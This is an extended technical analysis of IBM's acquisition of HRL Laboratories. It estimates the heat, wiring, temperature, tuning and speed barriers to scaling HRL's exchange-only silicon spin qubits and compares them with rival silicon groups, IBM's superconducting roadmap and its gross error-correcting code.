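If the surface-code threshold is 0.75%, an error rate of 0.3% gives Λ = 2.5 instead of 7.5. The code distance needed for a logical error rate of 1 in 10 billion then rises from 21 to 45, so a thousand logical qubits take about 4 million physical qubits instead of just under a million. A million physical qubits would therefore be enough only if HRL's average gates became as good as its best ones.

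### Heat from the controller

The controller uses up to 3.5 watts for a chip that can hold 18 qubits, or about 0.19 watts per qubit. At that rate, controlling a million qubits would produce 194 kilowatts of heat at 4 kelvin. HRL's refrigerator, a commercial Bluefors model, can remove about 6 watts from the controller, which is enough for 31 qubits. To control a million qubits in the same refrigerator, HRL would have to cut the power per qubit by a factor of about 32,000, to 6 microwatts.

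A much larger refrigerator would not solve the problem. The eight helium plants that cool the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, some of the most powerful in the world, can together remove about 144 kilowatts at 4.5 kelvin, three quarters of what HRL would need. Such plants use roughly 230 watts of electricity per watt of heat removed, so the cooling alone would take about 45 megawatts. Even a machine with 20,000 qubits, near the low end of estimates for useful computers, would produce 3.9 kilowatts of heat, 650 times what HRL's refrigerator can remove.

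These figures assume that power grows in proportion to the number of qubits, which is probably too pessimistic. HRL says, without giving details, that it has identified ways to reduce the power per qubit substantially through changes in architecture and scale, but did not need them for this processor.

HRL's measurements suggest where the controller could save power. Its analogue circuits use about 2 watts, and nearly as much when idle, but a typical output sends pulses less than a tenth of the time. Several qubits could therefore share one set of circuits through a demultiplexer, a switch that connects a single signal line to many electrodes in turn. If 500 qubits shared the analogue circuits that now serve one, the heat from those circuits would fall from 113 kilowatts to about 230 watts for a million qubits. The circuits would still have to become about 40 times more efficient, and the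 digital circuits would also need to use much less power. Transistors newer than the controller's 130-nanometre ones would help.

In *Energetics of Fault-Tolerant Spin-Qubit Quantum Computation*, Santos, Nath and colleagues (2026) use the same ratio of 500 electrodes per line to model a computer with about a million single-electron qubits. They estimate that the whole machine would draw about 100 kilowatts and that its cold parts would stay within the refrigerator's limits. Choosing the best ratio lowers the energy use in their model about a hundredfold. Some of the team work for Quobly, a French company that develops silicon qubits. The team did not model exchange-only qubits. Their two-dimensional design needs three electrodes per qubit, while HRL's chip needs about eight changing signals per qubit.

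Electrodes that share a line must either take turns, which slows the computer down, or receive the same voltage at the same time. Error correction suits simultaneous control because every part of a surface code repeats the same steps, but this works only if the dots are alike enough to need the same voltages.

The cables also limit how far power use can fall, however efficient the controller is. Each line acts as a capacitor of about 30 picofarads, so a 100-millivolt pulse uses about 0.3 picojoules. During HRL's distance-5 experiment, each qubit received about 2.8 million exchange pulses a second, and each pulse involved three electrodes. This used about 2.5 microwatts per qubit, or about 40% of the 6-microwatt target. Running the same pulses three times as fast would exceed the target unless HRL shortened the cables or lowered the pulse voltages.

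### Ten million lines

HRL's chip has 185 lines for 18 qubits, or about ten per qubit. A million qubits wired the same way would need about 10 million lines, which would fill 35,000 of HRL's ribbon cables. Each cable conducts about 10 microwatts of heat to the qubits, so together they would bring in 0.35 watts. The refrigerator can remove only about a milliwatt at 0.1 kelvin, so the cables would overload it at around 3,000 qubits.

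The lines also have to connect to the chip, and they will run out of space there long before the qubits do. The contacts on HRL's controller are a quarter of a millimetre apart, and 10 million contacts at that spacing would cover 0.64 square metres, the area of nine 300-millimetre wafers. But according to a 2026 review that PostQuantum summarises, millions of spin qubits could fit on a chip of 10 square millimetres, with an average qubit size of "100 nm²". Taken literally, these dimensions would allow 100 billion qubits, and even squares 100 nanometres on a side would allow a billion.

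Ordinary processors avoid this problem because circuits on the chip route signals from a few thousand external contacts to billions of transistors. HRL's qubit chip has no such circuits. HRL has a cold demultiplexer, which it uses to test chips nine dots at a time, but it has not used one to run error correction.

Putting the demultiplexers with the controller at 4 kelvin saves power but leaves 10 million lines to the qubits. Putting them beside the qubits removes most of those lines but adds heat where the refrigerator can remove the least. One milliwatt of cooling power, divided among a million qubits, allows one nanowatt per qubit. At HRL's highest pulse rates, switches as efficient as those of Bartee and colleagues would use about 4 microwatts per qubit, so the refrigerator could support only about 240 qubits.

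Superconducting machines have a similar problem. In *Integration and Resource Estimation of Cryoelectronics for Superconducting Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computers*, Kawabata (2026) expects them to divide the work between electronics at room temperature, silicon chips at 4 kelvin and superconducting logic, which can also work beside the qubits. HRL could try a similar division. It lists a manufacturable cable and better wiring on the qubit chip among the advances it still needs, and it has not published a design for either at this scale.

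### Would warmer qubits help?

HRL's processor runs at well below 1 kelvin, the temperature IBM gives for spin qubits, because preparing and reading out the qubits accurately requires what HRL calls "ultralow cryogenic temperatures".

Qubits are harder to prepare correctly at higher temperatures. Each one has to start in a singlet state, and the three triplet states are only about 200 microelectronvolts higher in energy. At temperature T, each triplet is e^(−E/kT) times as likely as the singlet, where E is the energy difference and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 0.15 kelvin, the average temperature of HRL's electrons, this rough calculation gives less than one wrong preparation in a million, and HRL's own estimate is even lower. At 1 kelvin, kT is 86 microelectronvolts, so each triplet is about a tenth as likely as the singlet, and nearly a quarter of preparations would fail.

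HRL would need an energy difference of about 700 microelectronvolts to reduce that error to 0.1% at 1 kelvin. The size and shape of the dots currently limit the energy difference, and smaller dots might raise that limit. The valley splittings would not prevent HRL from reaching 700 microelectronvolts, because they are larger than that.

Single-electron qubits have already worked above 1 kelvin. Early demonstrations include *Silicon quantum processor unit cell operation above one Kelvin* (2019), from a group in Sydney, and *High-fidelity two-qubit gates in silicon above one Kelvin* (2020), from Delft. In *High-fidelity operation and algorithmic initialisation of spin qubits above one kelvin*, Huang and colleagues (2023) achieved errors of 0.15% for one-qubit gates and 1.08% for two-qubit gates. They describe these errors as within the range required for fault tolerance, although the two-qubit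 error is slightly above the surface-code threshold. HRL's errors, at a much lower temperature, are 0.02% and 0.3%.

Huang and colleagues also got around the preparation problem by using gates and measurements to move the disorder out of the qubits instead of waiting for the electrons to settle. HRL would need both a version of this method for three-electron qubits and a readout that works at the higher temperature.

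In 2022 Camenzind and colleagues operated a qubit above 4 kelvin in a transistor-like silicon device. The qubit stored information in the spin of a hole, a missing electron that behaves like a positive charge. If large processors could work at that temperature, the qubits and their controller could share one stage of the refrigerator.

Running HRL's qubits at 1 kelvin would make it much easier to remove the heat from the cables and from any demultiplexers beside the qubits. It would not help with the controller's heat, which the refrigerator already removes at 4 kelvin, so HRL would still need the same 32,000-fold reduction there.

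### Tuning, uniformity and yield

To find the right voltages for a chip, HRL's software first adjusts the charge sensors, then loads one electron into each dot, finds voltages at which it can read the spins, and calibrates the exchange pulses. HRL calls this process "exploratory and non-deterministic". The software sometimes reaches a dead end and has to go back to earlier settings. Unattended runs can last for hours or days.

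HRL does not say how long it takes to tune one qubit. If it took an hour, tuning a million qubits one after another would take 114 years, and finishing in a day would require tuning about 42,000 at once. HRL has made tuning four to five times faster by working on several parts of a chip at once, mainly while loading electrons. It expects the tuning of larger chips to be "embarrassingly parallel", meaning that the work divides into independent tasks. This is plausible because distant dots hardly affect each other. However, each group of qubits would need its own sensor, and the electronics would have to operate all the sensors at once, which would add heat and wiring.

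A large machine would also have to keep correcting its tuning as it runs. During HRL's experiment with two logical qubits, the best threshold for telling 0 from 1 drifted slowly, and in some tests more than 2% of singlets gave the wrong result.

More uniform dots would make all of this easier, and HRL has made progress. HRL says it saw no evidence that low valley splitting affected any of its devices. In the distance-5 experiment, all the electrode voltages stayed below the controller's limit of 1 volt, and most pairs of dots needed similar pulse lengths. The two clear exceptions shared an electrode with a faulty connection on the circuit board. But these results come from small numbers of dots, and HRL still lists better uniformity among the advances it needs.

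Broken wires are a separate problem. According to PostQuantum's reading of HRL's data, more than 80% of chips in a recent production batch had at least 170 of their 188 wires working. On a chip with exactly 170 working wires, nearly 10% have failed. If each qubit depends on ten wires and the wires fail independently, about 36% of the qubits on that chip would work. For 99% to work, no more than about one wire in 1,000 could fail.

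Real chips should do better than this calculation suggests, because defects often cluster and HRL can group dots into qubits in ways that avoid a fault. An error-correcting code can also work around some missing qubits, though this weakens its protection. However, HRL tested these lines at room temperature, which shows whether the wires work but not whether the dots do.

The evidence from cold chips is encouraging but limited. HRL tested one 54-dot chip for controllable exchange between neighbouring dots and reports no failures among the pairs it tried. It skipped some pairs because of how its test system switches between dots, and stopped before the end of the chip for what it calls a non-technical reason. The ribbon cables are further along, as HRL says it routinely makes them with every line working.

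### Speed

HRL Laboratories says that silicon qubits are fast enough to finish error-corrected computations with "trillions of operations" in a useful time. Its experiments have not yet reached that speed. IBM plans for Starling to run 100 million logical gates. If each gate takes 21 rounds of error correction at code distance 21, running them in sequence would take about two days at HRL's 85 microseconds per round, or about 40 minutes at Willow's 1.1 microseconds. A trillion gates in sequence would take 57 years at HRL's speed. A large computer would perform many gates at once, but even at a thousand at a time, a trillion would take three weeks.

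HRL's gates would allow much faster rounds. A surface-code round normally has four layers of CNOTs, which would take 3.6 microseconds on HRL's processor, and a leakage reset would add 0.6 microseconds. Swaps would add more time, but the total could still be far below 85 microseconds if preparation and readout were faster.

In the distance-5 experiment, HRL had only two readout sites, so it had to move information to them by swaps. A larger chip with a sensor for every check qubit could read them all at once. Each reading also takes time because the signal is weak. HRL's amplifier has the least noise for signals of 100 to 200 kilohertz, which take 5 to 10 microseconds per cycle. HRL already reads faster than this and accepts the extra noise. It proposes using a quieter transistor in the amplifier and reducing stray capacitance in the wiring.

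Shorter gates are another possibility. *Scaling up silicon-based quantum processors* describes an exchange-only qubit in which all three electrons interact continuously and the control pulses overlap. Petta, a physicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote the paper and has a financial interest in HRL, says that extending this work may lead to more efficient two-qubit gates. HRL deliberately spaces out the pulses in its present CNOT, so faster gates would need cleaner signals. The higher pulse rate would also increase the heat.

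Ladd acknowledged many of these problems in 2023, when HRL published results from its earlier two-qubit device. In remarks reproduced by SciTechDaily, he called error, scale, speed, uniformity and crosstalk real challenges but said that "none of these requires a miracle". That is fair for each problem separately, but the solutions conflict, since faster operation produces more heat and shared wiring requires more uniform dots.

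### How other silicon groups plan to scale

Intel is HRL's closest rival because it has also built exchange-only qubits. *A Four-Qubit Exchange-Only Quantum Processor On Intel's Tunnel Falls* describes a processor with four such qubits on the company's 12-dot chip. Intel makes its chips on 300-millimetre wafers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints very fine patterns over a large area much faster than HRL's electron beam can draw them. Intel has also supplied a 12-dot chip to Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, and the next step, according to Converge Digest, is hundreds of dots.

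Intel's factory methods may help with uniformity. *Control-Noise Trade-offs in Industrially Integrated 28Si/SiGe Spin-1/2 Qubits* (2026) found that Intel's qubits varied less from one to another in several properties, including the microwave power they needed. These were single-electron qubits, so the result is only indirect evidence about exchange pulses. Intel can also test whole wafers at 1.7 kelvin, using a machine described on the London Science Museum's blog, so it can find faulty dots before cutting up a wafer. HRL's room-temperature wafer tests check only the wiring.

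Diraq works with imec, a Belgian research centre that runs a 300-millimetre pilot line. In *Eight-Qubit Operation of a 300 mm SiMOS Foundry-Fabricated Device*, Nickl, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned and controlled a row of eight single-electron qubits. The journal version appeared in July 2026, and Diraq (2026) announced it jointly with imec. According to PostQuantum's *Diraq Eight-Qubit Foundry Silicon Array* (2026), the electrodes repeat every 90 nanometres and the readout sensors sit at the two ends of the row. The row cannot grow longer without changing this layout, because the qubits in the middle would be too far from a sensor.

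Diraq's founder, Andrew Dzurak, says in The Quantum Insider's *Diraq Demonstrates Scaled Foundry-Fabricated Silicon-Based Qubit Array Made at imec* that the company enlarged its array in nine months without changing the manufacturing process. The article also reports Diraq's claim that its full-scale computer will take up no more space than the equipment for eight qubits. The company hopes to do this by putting millions of qubits and a similar number of transistors on one chip. This would remove most of the cables, but the transistors would produce heat beside the qubits. Operation above 1 kelvin, which Dzurak, Huang and others demonstrated, is therefore especially valuable to Diraq.

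Imec is also working on finer patterns. Tom's Hardware reports that Imec has made a quantum dot device with High-NA EUV, the most advanced form of this lithography, and that the advance is in manufacturing rather than qubit design.

The London company Quantum Motion makes quantum dots and ordinary transistor circuits with commercial chip processes. Its Brixton chip has more than 4,000 quantum dot devices, according to Mapping Ignorance's *The silicon advantage* (2026). This is far more than HRL's 54 dots, but a dot on a test chip is not yet a working qubit that can run gates with its neighbours. HRL Laboratories' *Semiconductor Spin Qubits* quotes John Morton of Quantum Motion saying the company also has a complete, programmable quantum computer based on industrial transistor technology.

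QuTech, the quantum research institute in Delft, moves electrons instead of packing all the qubits next to each other. Spacing qubits apart makes room for wires and sensors, and a few repeating signals can carry an electron along a track of any length. HRL's swaps need no separate tracks, but every step takes more pulses.

| Group | Type of qubit | Largest published device or test | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
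| HRL | Exchange-only | 7 qubits together, on a chip with room for 18 | Own 200-millimetre line; electron beam for the finest parts |
| Intel | Exchange-only and single-electron | 4 exchange-only qubits on a 12-dot chip | 300-millimetre line with EUV |
| Diraq and imec | Single-electron | 8 qubits in a row | 300-millimetre pilot line |
| Quantum Motion | Silicon quantum dots | More than 4,000 dot devices on one chip | Commercial transistor process |
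| QuTech | Single-electron | 5 entangled qubits, one of them mobile | Research device |

HRL has gone further than these groups in running repeated error correction entirely from a cold controller, while Intel and imec have more advanced production lines. PostQuantum reports that on the day IBM announced the HRL agreement, Intel's Japanese subsidiary began a project with Hitachi and the Japanese research institute AIST to make silicon spin qubits with 18A, one of Intel's newest processes for making ordinary processors.

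## IBM's superconducting machines and where spin qubits would fit

All the machines on IBM's published roadmap use superconducting qubits, so none of them depends on solving the problems of large silicon processors. The roadmap has two branches. Nighthawk processors run programs for customers today, without full error correction. A separate series of chips, beginning with Loon, leads to Starling in 2029 and later to the larger Blue Jay. IBM expects Starling to be the first fault-tolerant quantum computer.

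### Nighthawk

In September 2026 IBM released Nighthawk r2, a chip with 120 usable qubits. Most of them connect to four neighbours, and 218 couplers switch these connections on and off. Another 120 elements reset the qubits. When the chip connects a qubit to its reset element, the time the qubit holds its energy drops from about 200 microseconds to 25 nanoseconds, so the qubit quickly falls to its 0 state. This fast reset lets the chip run 100,000 circuits per second, compared with about 4,000 for IBM's earlier Heron chips.

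Fast resets also help with error correction, where check qubits have to return to 0 before every round. IBM's older method measured a qubit and flipped it if the result was 1, which did not work for leaked qubits. The new method erases whatever the qubit held, so it suits check qubits better than data qubits. HRL's leakage reset leaves an unleaked qubit unchanged, so it can act on data qubits too.

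Nighthawk r2 gives accurate results for circuits of more than 7,500 gates. NAND Research points out that IBM had set this target for the end of 2026 and reached it early. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per gate, only about one run in 1,800 of such a circuit would be free of errors. To compensate, IBM uses probabilistic error amplification. It runs the circuit with the noise increased by several known amounts, then extrapolates the results to zero noise. This can give an accurate average over many runs, but it does not make any single run reliable, so it cannot replace fault tolerance.

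IBM's other main goal for 2026 was quantum advantage, a computation that a quantum computer performs better than any known classical method. Earlier claims relied on random circuit sampling, in which the quantum computer's output becomes impractical to check just as it becomes hard for classical computers to imitate. In July, IBM and the University of Chicago reported a more structured version of this task that is still hard for classical computers but whose results can be trusted. In *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, Vellante (2026) considers the goal generally accepted as met and reports that Gambetta's next target is to show an impact on industry by 2028.

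At its developer conference on 11 November, IBM (2026) announced its next chip, Nighthawk r3. IBM intends it to run 10,000 operations on 520 programmable qubits, and plans to link two of these chips in 2027. Each chip will have 2,034 physical elements. That total fits a 20 by 26 grid with 520 qubits, 520 reset elements and 994 couplers, one for each pair of neighbouring qubits. The same calculation works for Nighthawk r2 with a 10 by 12 grid.

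The announcement changed IBM's plan. IBM had intended to reach 1,080 qubits by connecting nine 120-qubit chips, according to Ramesh (2026) in *IBM expands quantum roadmap with 520-qubit Nighthawk processor*. In *Jeden procesor kwantowy to za mało*, published in the Polish magazine Chip, Łysoń (2026) asks whether IBM's engineers found a better way to build large chips or found connecting many chips harder than they expected.

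Both may be true. IBM has linked two older Nighthawk chips with four l-couplers, its name for connections between separate chips. Łysoń and Ramesh report that these transferred a quantum state with 99.3% accuracy, which Łysoń says was the best result. Dotson (2026), in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*, gives 99.4%. IBM is aiming for 99.9%, so it has to cut the error by a factor of six or seven. Because connecting two chips takes only one junction, while connecting nine takes at least eight, the new plan lets IBM pass 1,000 qubits while its links are still mediocre.

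The junction will also be narrow, since Łysoń reports that ten l-couplers will connect the two r3 chips. If the grid really measures 20 by 26, at most half of the qubits along the joined edge will be coupled to a qubit on the other chip. IBM can accept that for Nighthawk, but Starling will consist of many linked modules, so the change only postpones the need for good links.

### From Loon to Blue Jay

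| Machine | IBM's date | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loon | 2025 | Test long connections within a chip | Delivered, with 112 qubits |
| Kookaburra | 2026 | Combine a quantum memory and a logic unit in one module | No public report of a demonstration |
| Cockatoo | 2027 | Entangle two Kookaburra modules | Planned |
| Starling | 2029 | Run 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits | Planned |
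| Blue Jay | First 2033, now the mid-2030s | Run 1 billion gates on 2,000 logical qubits | Planned |

Loon introduced c-couplers, which connect distant qubits on the same chip. According to IBM's *The future of computing is quantum-centric*, they allow each qubit up to six connections, which IBM's error-correcting code requires. IBM did not expect Loon to work as a fault-tolerant memory straight away. IBM's Oliver Dial explains in Live Science's *IBM unveils two new quantum processors* that all 112-plus copies of the new features would have to work extremely well, and that the yield might be low at first.

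A fault-tolerant machine also needs a decoder fast enough to keep pace with the qubits, or unprocessed results pile up. SiliconANGLE's *IBM unveils Loon and Nighthawk, next-generation processors for scalable, fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2025) reports that IBM had decoded results in under 480 nanoseconds, well within the microsecond or so that a round of checks takes on a superconducting chip. HRL's processor would have given a decoder far more time, at about 85 microseconds per round.

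Kookaburra is IBM's most important remaining milestone for 2026. In its June 2025 plan, IBM described it as the company's first modular processor to store and process encoded information. As far as public reports show, IBM had not demonstrated it by early December. A delay of a few months would matter mainly because every later machine on this branch consists of connected modules like Kookaburra's, and IBM has left only about three years between the first module and a complete Starling.

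IBM has made more visible progress with refrigeration. In August 2026, it joined two cryogenic modules into a single cold space, and it intends to extend this design until it can link hundreds of chips (IBM, 2026). Łysoń reports that the two modules cooled to below 0.015 kelvin in less than five days.

IBM's date for Blue Jay has become less definite. In June 2025 it was 2033, according to Stocktwits' *IBM Plans To Build ‘Starling’ Quantum Computer By 2029*. IBM's roadmap page gave it as "By 2033+", which could also mean any later year. IBM moved the date to the "mid-2030s" when it announced the HRL agreement in July 2026, and repeated that date when the purchase closed. IBM has not called this a delay and says its roadmap is on course, but "mid-2030s" implies a date one to three years later than the 2025 plan did. Starling's date has not changed.

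### How IBM's code works

Both machines depend on a family of error-correcting codes called bivariate bicycle codes. Sergey Bravyi, Gambetta and four other IBM researchers published the best-known one in *Nature* in 2024. It is a 144,12,12 code, meaning 144 data qubits hold 12 logical qubits with a code distance of 12. Another 144 qubits perform the checks, for a total of 288. IBM calls this code the gross code, because a gross is 144.

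One way to picture the code is as a grid of 72 cells, 12 across and 6 down. Opposite edges of the grid join, so that a step off the right side leads back to the left. Each cell contains two data qubits, L and R, and two check qubits, one for phase flips and one for bit flips. The phase-flip check in column i and row j acts on six data qubits:

L(i+3, j), L(i, j+1), L(i, j+2), R(i, j+3), R(i+1, j), R(i+2, j)

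The bit-flip check in the same cell acts on

L(i, j−3), L(i−1, j), L(i−2, j), R(i−3, j), R(i, j−1), R(i, j−2)

The checks work as in HRL's 4,2,2 code, but each covers six qubits instead of four. Every data qubit belongs to three checks of each type. A single bit flip therefore triggers three bit-flip checks, and the decoder uses the pattern of triggered checks to find which qubit flipped.

The two lists prevent the measurement of one check from scrambling the result of another, a problem that every quantum code has to solve. This would happen if a bit-flip check and a phase-flip check shared exactly one qubit. If they share two, the disturbances cancel. The second list is the first with L and R exchanged and the signs reversed, so whenever two checks of different types share an L qubit, they also share an R qubit. For example, the phase-flip check in cell (0, 0) and the bit-flip check in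 cell (4, 0) share only L(3, 0) and R(1, 0).

The number of logical qubits depends on the number of independent checks. Each one fixes one property of the 144 data qubits, which leaves room for one fewer logical qubit. The results of 12 of the 144 checks follow from the rest, so 132 are independent and the code has 144 − 132 = 12 logical qubits. The distance is harder to derive, and the researchers found it by computer. A distance of 12 means that the code can correct any five errors.

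A surface code of distance 12 takes 287 physical qubits to encode one logical qubit, so the gross code encodes twelve with almost the same number. Long connections make this possible. Bravyi, David Poulin and Barbara Terhal proved in 2010 that if all the checks on a flat chip are local, the ratio kd²/n can't exceed a fixed limit that depends on how far the checks reach. Here n is the number of data qubits, k the number of logical qubits and d the distance. The ratio is 1 for the surface code and 12 for the gross code.

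Four of each qubit's six connections can still be short, leading to its nearest neighbours, if the 288 qubits are suitably ordered on a 24-by-12 grid. The other two reach six steps in one direction and three in the other. A flat chip also needs links between opposite edges, because the pattern wraps around. IBM's researchers showed that two layers of wiring can route all the connections without crossings, and Loon's c-couplers are a first version of this wiring. One round of checks takes 864 CNOTs, in seven successive layers.

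Starling's 200 logical qubits would need at least 17 blocks of the gross code, or 4,896 physical qubits. Blue Jay's 2,000 would need 167 blocks, or about 48,000 physical qubits. Both totals leave out the qubits that perform logical gates. Blue Jay might also need a larger code in the same family, which holds 12 logical qubits at distance 18 but uses twice as many physical qubits per block. The gross code still needs far fewer physical qubits than distance-12 surface codes, which would take 57,400 for Starling.

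The gross code still needs better hardware. Yoder and colleagues estimate that measurements joining two blocks would fail far too often for Starling if the physical error rate stayed at 1 in 1,000.

### Why HRL's chip cannot run the code

HRL's chip can hold 18 qubits, but the gross code needs 288. A larger chip of the same design would still lack the necessary connections, because each qubit would have at most four neighbours and the code requires six.

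HRL could bring distant qubits together by swapping their states along the grid, which is easier for exchange-only qubits than for most others. Two qubits that are six steps apart in one direction and three in the other need eight swaps to become neighbours and eight more to return. If each swap takes 15 pulses, as in HRL's 2022 device, the swaps add 240 pulses to the CNOT. At the CNOT's average error of 8×10⁻⁵ per pulse, they add an error of about 1.9%.

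Only a third of the code's CNOTs are long, so the average error per CNOT would be about 0.9%. Bravyi and colleagues found an error threshold of about 0.7% for these codes, so a larger code would increase the logical error rate. If every pulse were as accurate as those in HRL's best CNOT, the average would fall to about 0.3%, and the code would start to reduce errors. But these estimates leave out the links between opposite edges and errors in waiting qubits. The 288 long CNOTs in each round would also take about 4,600 swaps, many of which would block each other.

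The simplest alternative is a surface code, which needs connections only between nearest neighbours. The smallest useful version has 17 qubits, five of which need four neighbours each. HRL's present chip is a three-by-six grid with only four positions that have four neighbours, so HRL would have to add some swaps. A chip with more rows would not have this problem.

The surface code needs many qubits, but spin qubits are so small that this would hardly affect the size of the chip. At ten square micrometres each, the 57,400 qubits needed for a machine like Starling would fit in less than one square millimetre. But at HRL's present 0.19 watts per qubit, controlling the qubits would produce 11 kilowatts of heat with the surface code and just under one with the gross code, both far more than HRL's refrigerator can remove. The gross code needs fewer qubits, which would help a silicon machine mainly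 by reducing heat and wiring rather than by saving space.

Moving electrons would avoid most of the swaps. The Delft group used one moving electron to check four qubits together, but a gross-code check involves six. The electrons would also have to travel farther than in the Delft experiment. If each qubit takes up ten square micrometres, neighbouring qubits are about 3 micrometres apart, and a long connection covers about 28 micrometres along the grid, more than twenty times the Delft distance. HRL would have to move three electrons to carry the full state of an exchange-only qubit, and they would experience different magnetic fields along the way.

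Longer links like IBM's c-couplers are the least developed option for spin qubits. A superconducting circuit responds strongly to the electric and magnetic fields that such a coupler carries, but an electron's spin responds only weakly. Another Delft experiment coupled two single-electron spins 250 micrometres apart through a superconducting resonator. It needed tiny magnets on the chip to make the spins respond to electric fields. HRL chose exchange-only qubits partly to avoid such magnets.

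In its introduction to spin qubits, IBM says it expects them, once mature, to run large circuits "with low overhead". It has not said which error-correcting code would achieve this. With the surface code, spin qubits would need about twelve times as many physical qubits per logical qubit as IBM's superconducting design, so the claim holds only if "overhead" refers to the machine's cost or size, or if HRL finds a way to make long connections between qubits.

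### Spin qubits at IBM before HRL

IBM had worked on spin qubits for decades before it bought HRL. In 1998 DiVincenzo, then at IBM, and Daniel Loss of the University of Basel started much of the field when they published their proposal to build a quantum computer from electron spins in quantum dots. IBM's Zurich laboratory later began experiments. It worked with Basel on the hole qubit that Camenzind and colleagues operated above 4 kelvin, and it is a partner in NCCR SPIN, the Swiss research centre. In 2024 a Zurich team published measurements of germanium hole qubits in *Nature Materials*.

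This work was small compared with IBM's superconducting programme and used different qubits from HRL's. But it meant IBM had people who could judge HRL's results, and the purchase expanded research IBM had long pursued. IBM is therefore less likely to have turned to spin qubits because of sudden trouble with its superconducting machines.

### Three explanations of the purchase

IBM describes spin qubits as a complement to its superconducting ones that will matter in the next decade. Its actions since the purchase are consistent with this. The machines it presented in November are superconducting, and it has published no date for a spin-qubit computer. Quantum Computing Report (2026) calls HRL's technology an additional track towards millions of physical qubits, and NAND Research's *IBM Acquires HRL Laboratories, Adds Silicon-Spin Qubits to Its Quantum Portfolio* describes it as a second hardware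 path. "Track" overstates the current status of the spin-qubit work, which has no milestones yet.

Outside analysts more often describe the purchase as a hedge. The industry analyst Doug Finke compares it to an insurance policy. He argues that computing has switched transistor types several times, and that large companies such as Kodak have suffered when they missed a change of technology. Superconducting qubits are the most mature today, but another type could overtake them. He cites a projection by the analysis firm GQI that a superconducting system will fit no more than a few thousand qubits in one module. Larger systems will have to network several modules, which costs money and requires good links. Finke adds that cost per qubit will become important once customers can choose between suppliers, and that Diraq already talks of one dollar per qubit.

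IBM's plans lend this some support. Starling and Blue Jay will need many linked chips, and IBM's best published link still has about seven times the error IBM wants. Gambetta has also said the size of superconducting qubits will become a concern after Blue Jay. The insurance also cost less than IBM spends on research and development in six weeks. Blue Jay's vaguer date is weaker evidence, because IBM may just have worded it more loosely in an announcement about something else.

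Spin qubits are a useful hedge for IBM only against problems they are unlikely to share with superconducting qubits. They would help if superconducting machines became too large or too expensive. They would not help with wiring or the heat of control electronics, which are at least as serious for HRL's qubits, or with gate errors, since HRL's average CNOT is no more accurate than the gates on good superconducting chips.

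The first and second explanations are compatible, since IBM can hope that spin qubits will take over after Blue Jay and also value them in case Blue Jay falls short. The explanations differ mainly in how likely IBM thinks Blue Jay is to fall short, and IBM has published nothing that indicates its view.

A third possibility is that IBM wanted HRL's engineers and electronics as much as its qubits. The Next Web (2026) calls the purchase "a hedge, and more", arguing that HRL's control chips, interconnects and packaging will help IBM whichever type of qubit succeeds. When the purchase closed, IBM said it expected such technology to strengthen its quantum hardware roadmap, and the machines with dates on that roadmap are superconducting.

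HRL's cold controller is a poor fit for IBM's superconducting machines, because their qubits need microwave pulses and the controller produces none. It comes closer to what IBM's couplers need, since these respond to slower pulses of current. Couplers and reset elements make up 1,514 of the 2,034 elements in Nighthawk r3. But HRL's controller uses about 23 milliwatts per output, so giving each of them an output would produce about 35 watts of heat, roughly six times what HRL's refrigerator can remove. IBM also has its own cold control chips, including one for superconducting qubits that its engineers presented in 2022, made with a far newer process than HRL's.

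HRL's ribbon cable looks more useful. If each element of Nighthawk r3 needed one line, seven cables of 296 lines would be enough, and HRL measured very little crosstalk at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz, a range that includes IBM's microwave pulses. But seven cables would bring in up to 70 microwatts of heat, several times what a refrigerator can typically remove at 0.02 kelvin, so IBM would have to draw off most of it at a warmer stage. Superconducting lines also carry noise from the warm end to the cold end with almost no loss, so superconducting qubits would need filters or attenuators to block it.

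The staff may be the easiest part to transfer. People who know how to build low-noise chips, packages and cables for very low temperatures can work on either type of qubit, and there are few of them. HRL also benefits, because IBM has a large base of customers and software developers. Finke notes that HRL has never had much of a commercial business in quantum computing. Its spinQICK control system seems to have few users beyond a small number of universities.

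IBM's long-term interest in spin qubits is the best-supported explanation for the purchase, since it fits the company's statements, its schedule and its earlier research in Zurich. Control electronics alone would hardly justify the purchase, because the most advanced piece, the controller, is the one IBM can use least in its present machines. That judgement would change if HRL's cables or packaging appeared in Cockatoo or Starling. A spin-qubit machine with a target date on IBM's roadmap, especially one due before Blue Jay, would be a sign that the company had become less confident in superconducting qubits.

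### Other companies with a second kind of qubit

IBM is one of several quantum companies that have recently broadened their hardware. It did so by adding a new kind of qubit, but not all of the others have.

IonQ stores its qubits in electrically trapped ions. In 2025 it agreed to buy Oxford Ionics for about $1.1 billion, probably more than IBM paid for HRL. Oxford Ionics also uses trapped ions but, as Finke explains, controls them with microwaves, whereas IonQ had used lasers. The purchase therefore changed how IonQ runs its gates but not the type of qubit it uses.

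D-Wave went somewhat further in January 2026, when it bought Quantum Circuits, a company founded by Yale physicists, for $550 million. D-Wave's main products are quantum annealers, superconducting machines that search for good solutions to optimisation problems and do not run general quantum programs. Quantum Circuits makes gate-based processors in which each qubit is a pair of microwave cavities, a design that makes the most common error easy to detect. D-Wave gained a different kind of computer but still works with superconducting circuits.

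Google has invested in both superconducting and neutral-atom qubits. In 2025 it bought Atlantic Quantum, whose qubits are superconducting but differ from Google's. Atlantic Quantum worked on a circuit called the fluxonium, although Finke describes its qubits as dual-rail cavities, which is the design of Quantum Circuits. Google has also invested in QuEra, which uses neutral atoms held by laser light, and has started its own neutral-atom programme in Colorado.

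Google's work on neutral atoms is the closest parallel to IBM's purchase, because it also adds a physically different kind of qubit, but the two additions have opposite strengths. Lasers can move atoms across the array during a computation so that any two can meet, which suits codes with long connections. Neutral atoms therefore give Google the connections its chips lack, though their gates and measurements are slow. HRL's qubits are small and resemble ordinary chips, but they lack the long connections that IBM's error correction depends on.

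### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA, the US military's research agency, is independently assessing which of these approaches can work. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, launched in 2024, aims to determine whether anyone can build, by 2033, a fault-tolerant quantum computer whose results are worth more than it costs. In Stage A, companies describe their concept for such a machine. In Stage B, which DARPA planned to last about a year, its experts examine the detailed research plan and its risks. Stage C tests whether the hardware works as the company says it will.

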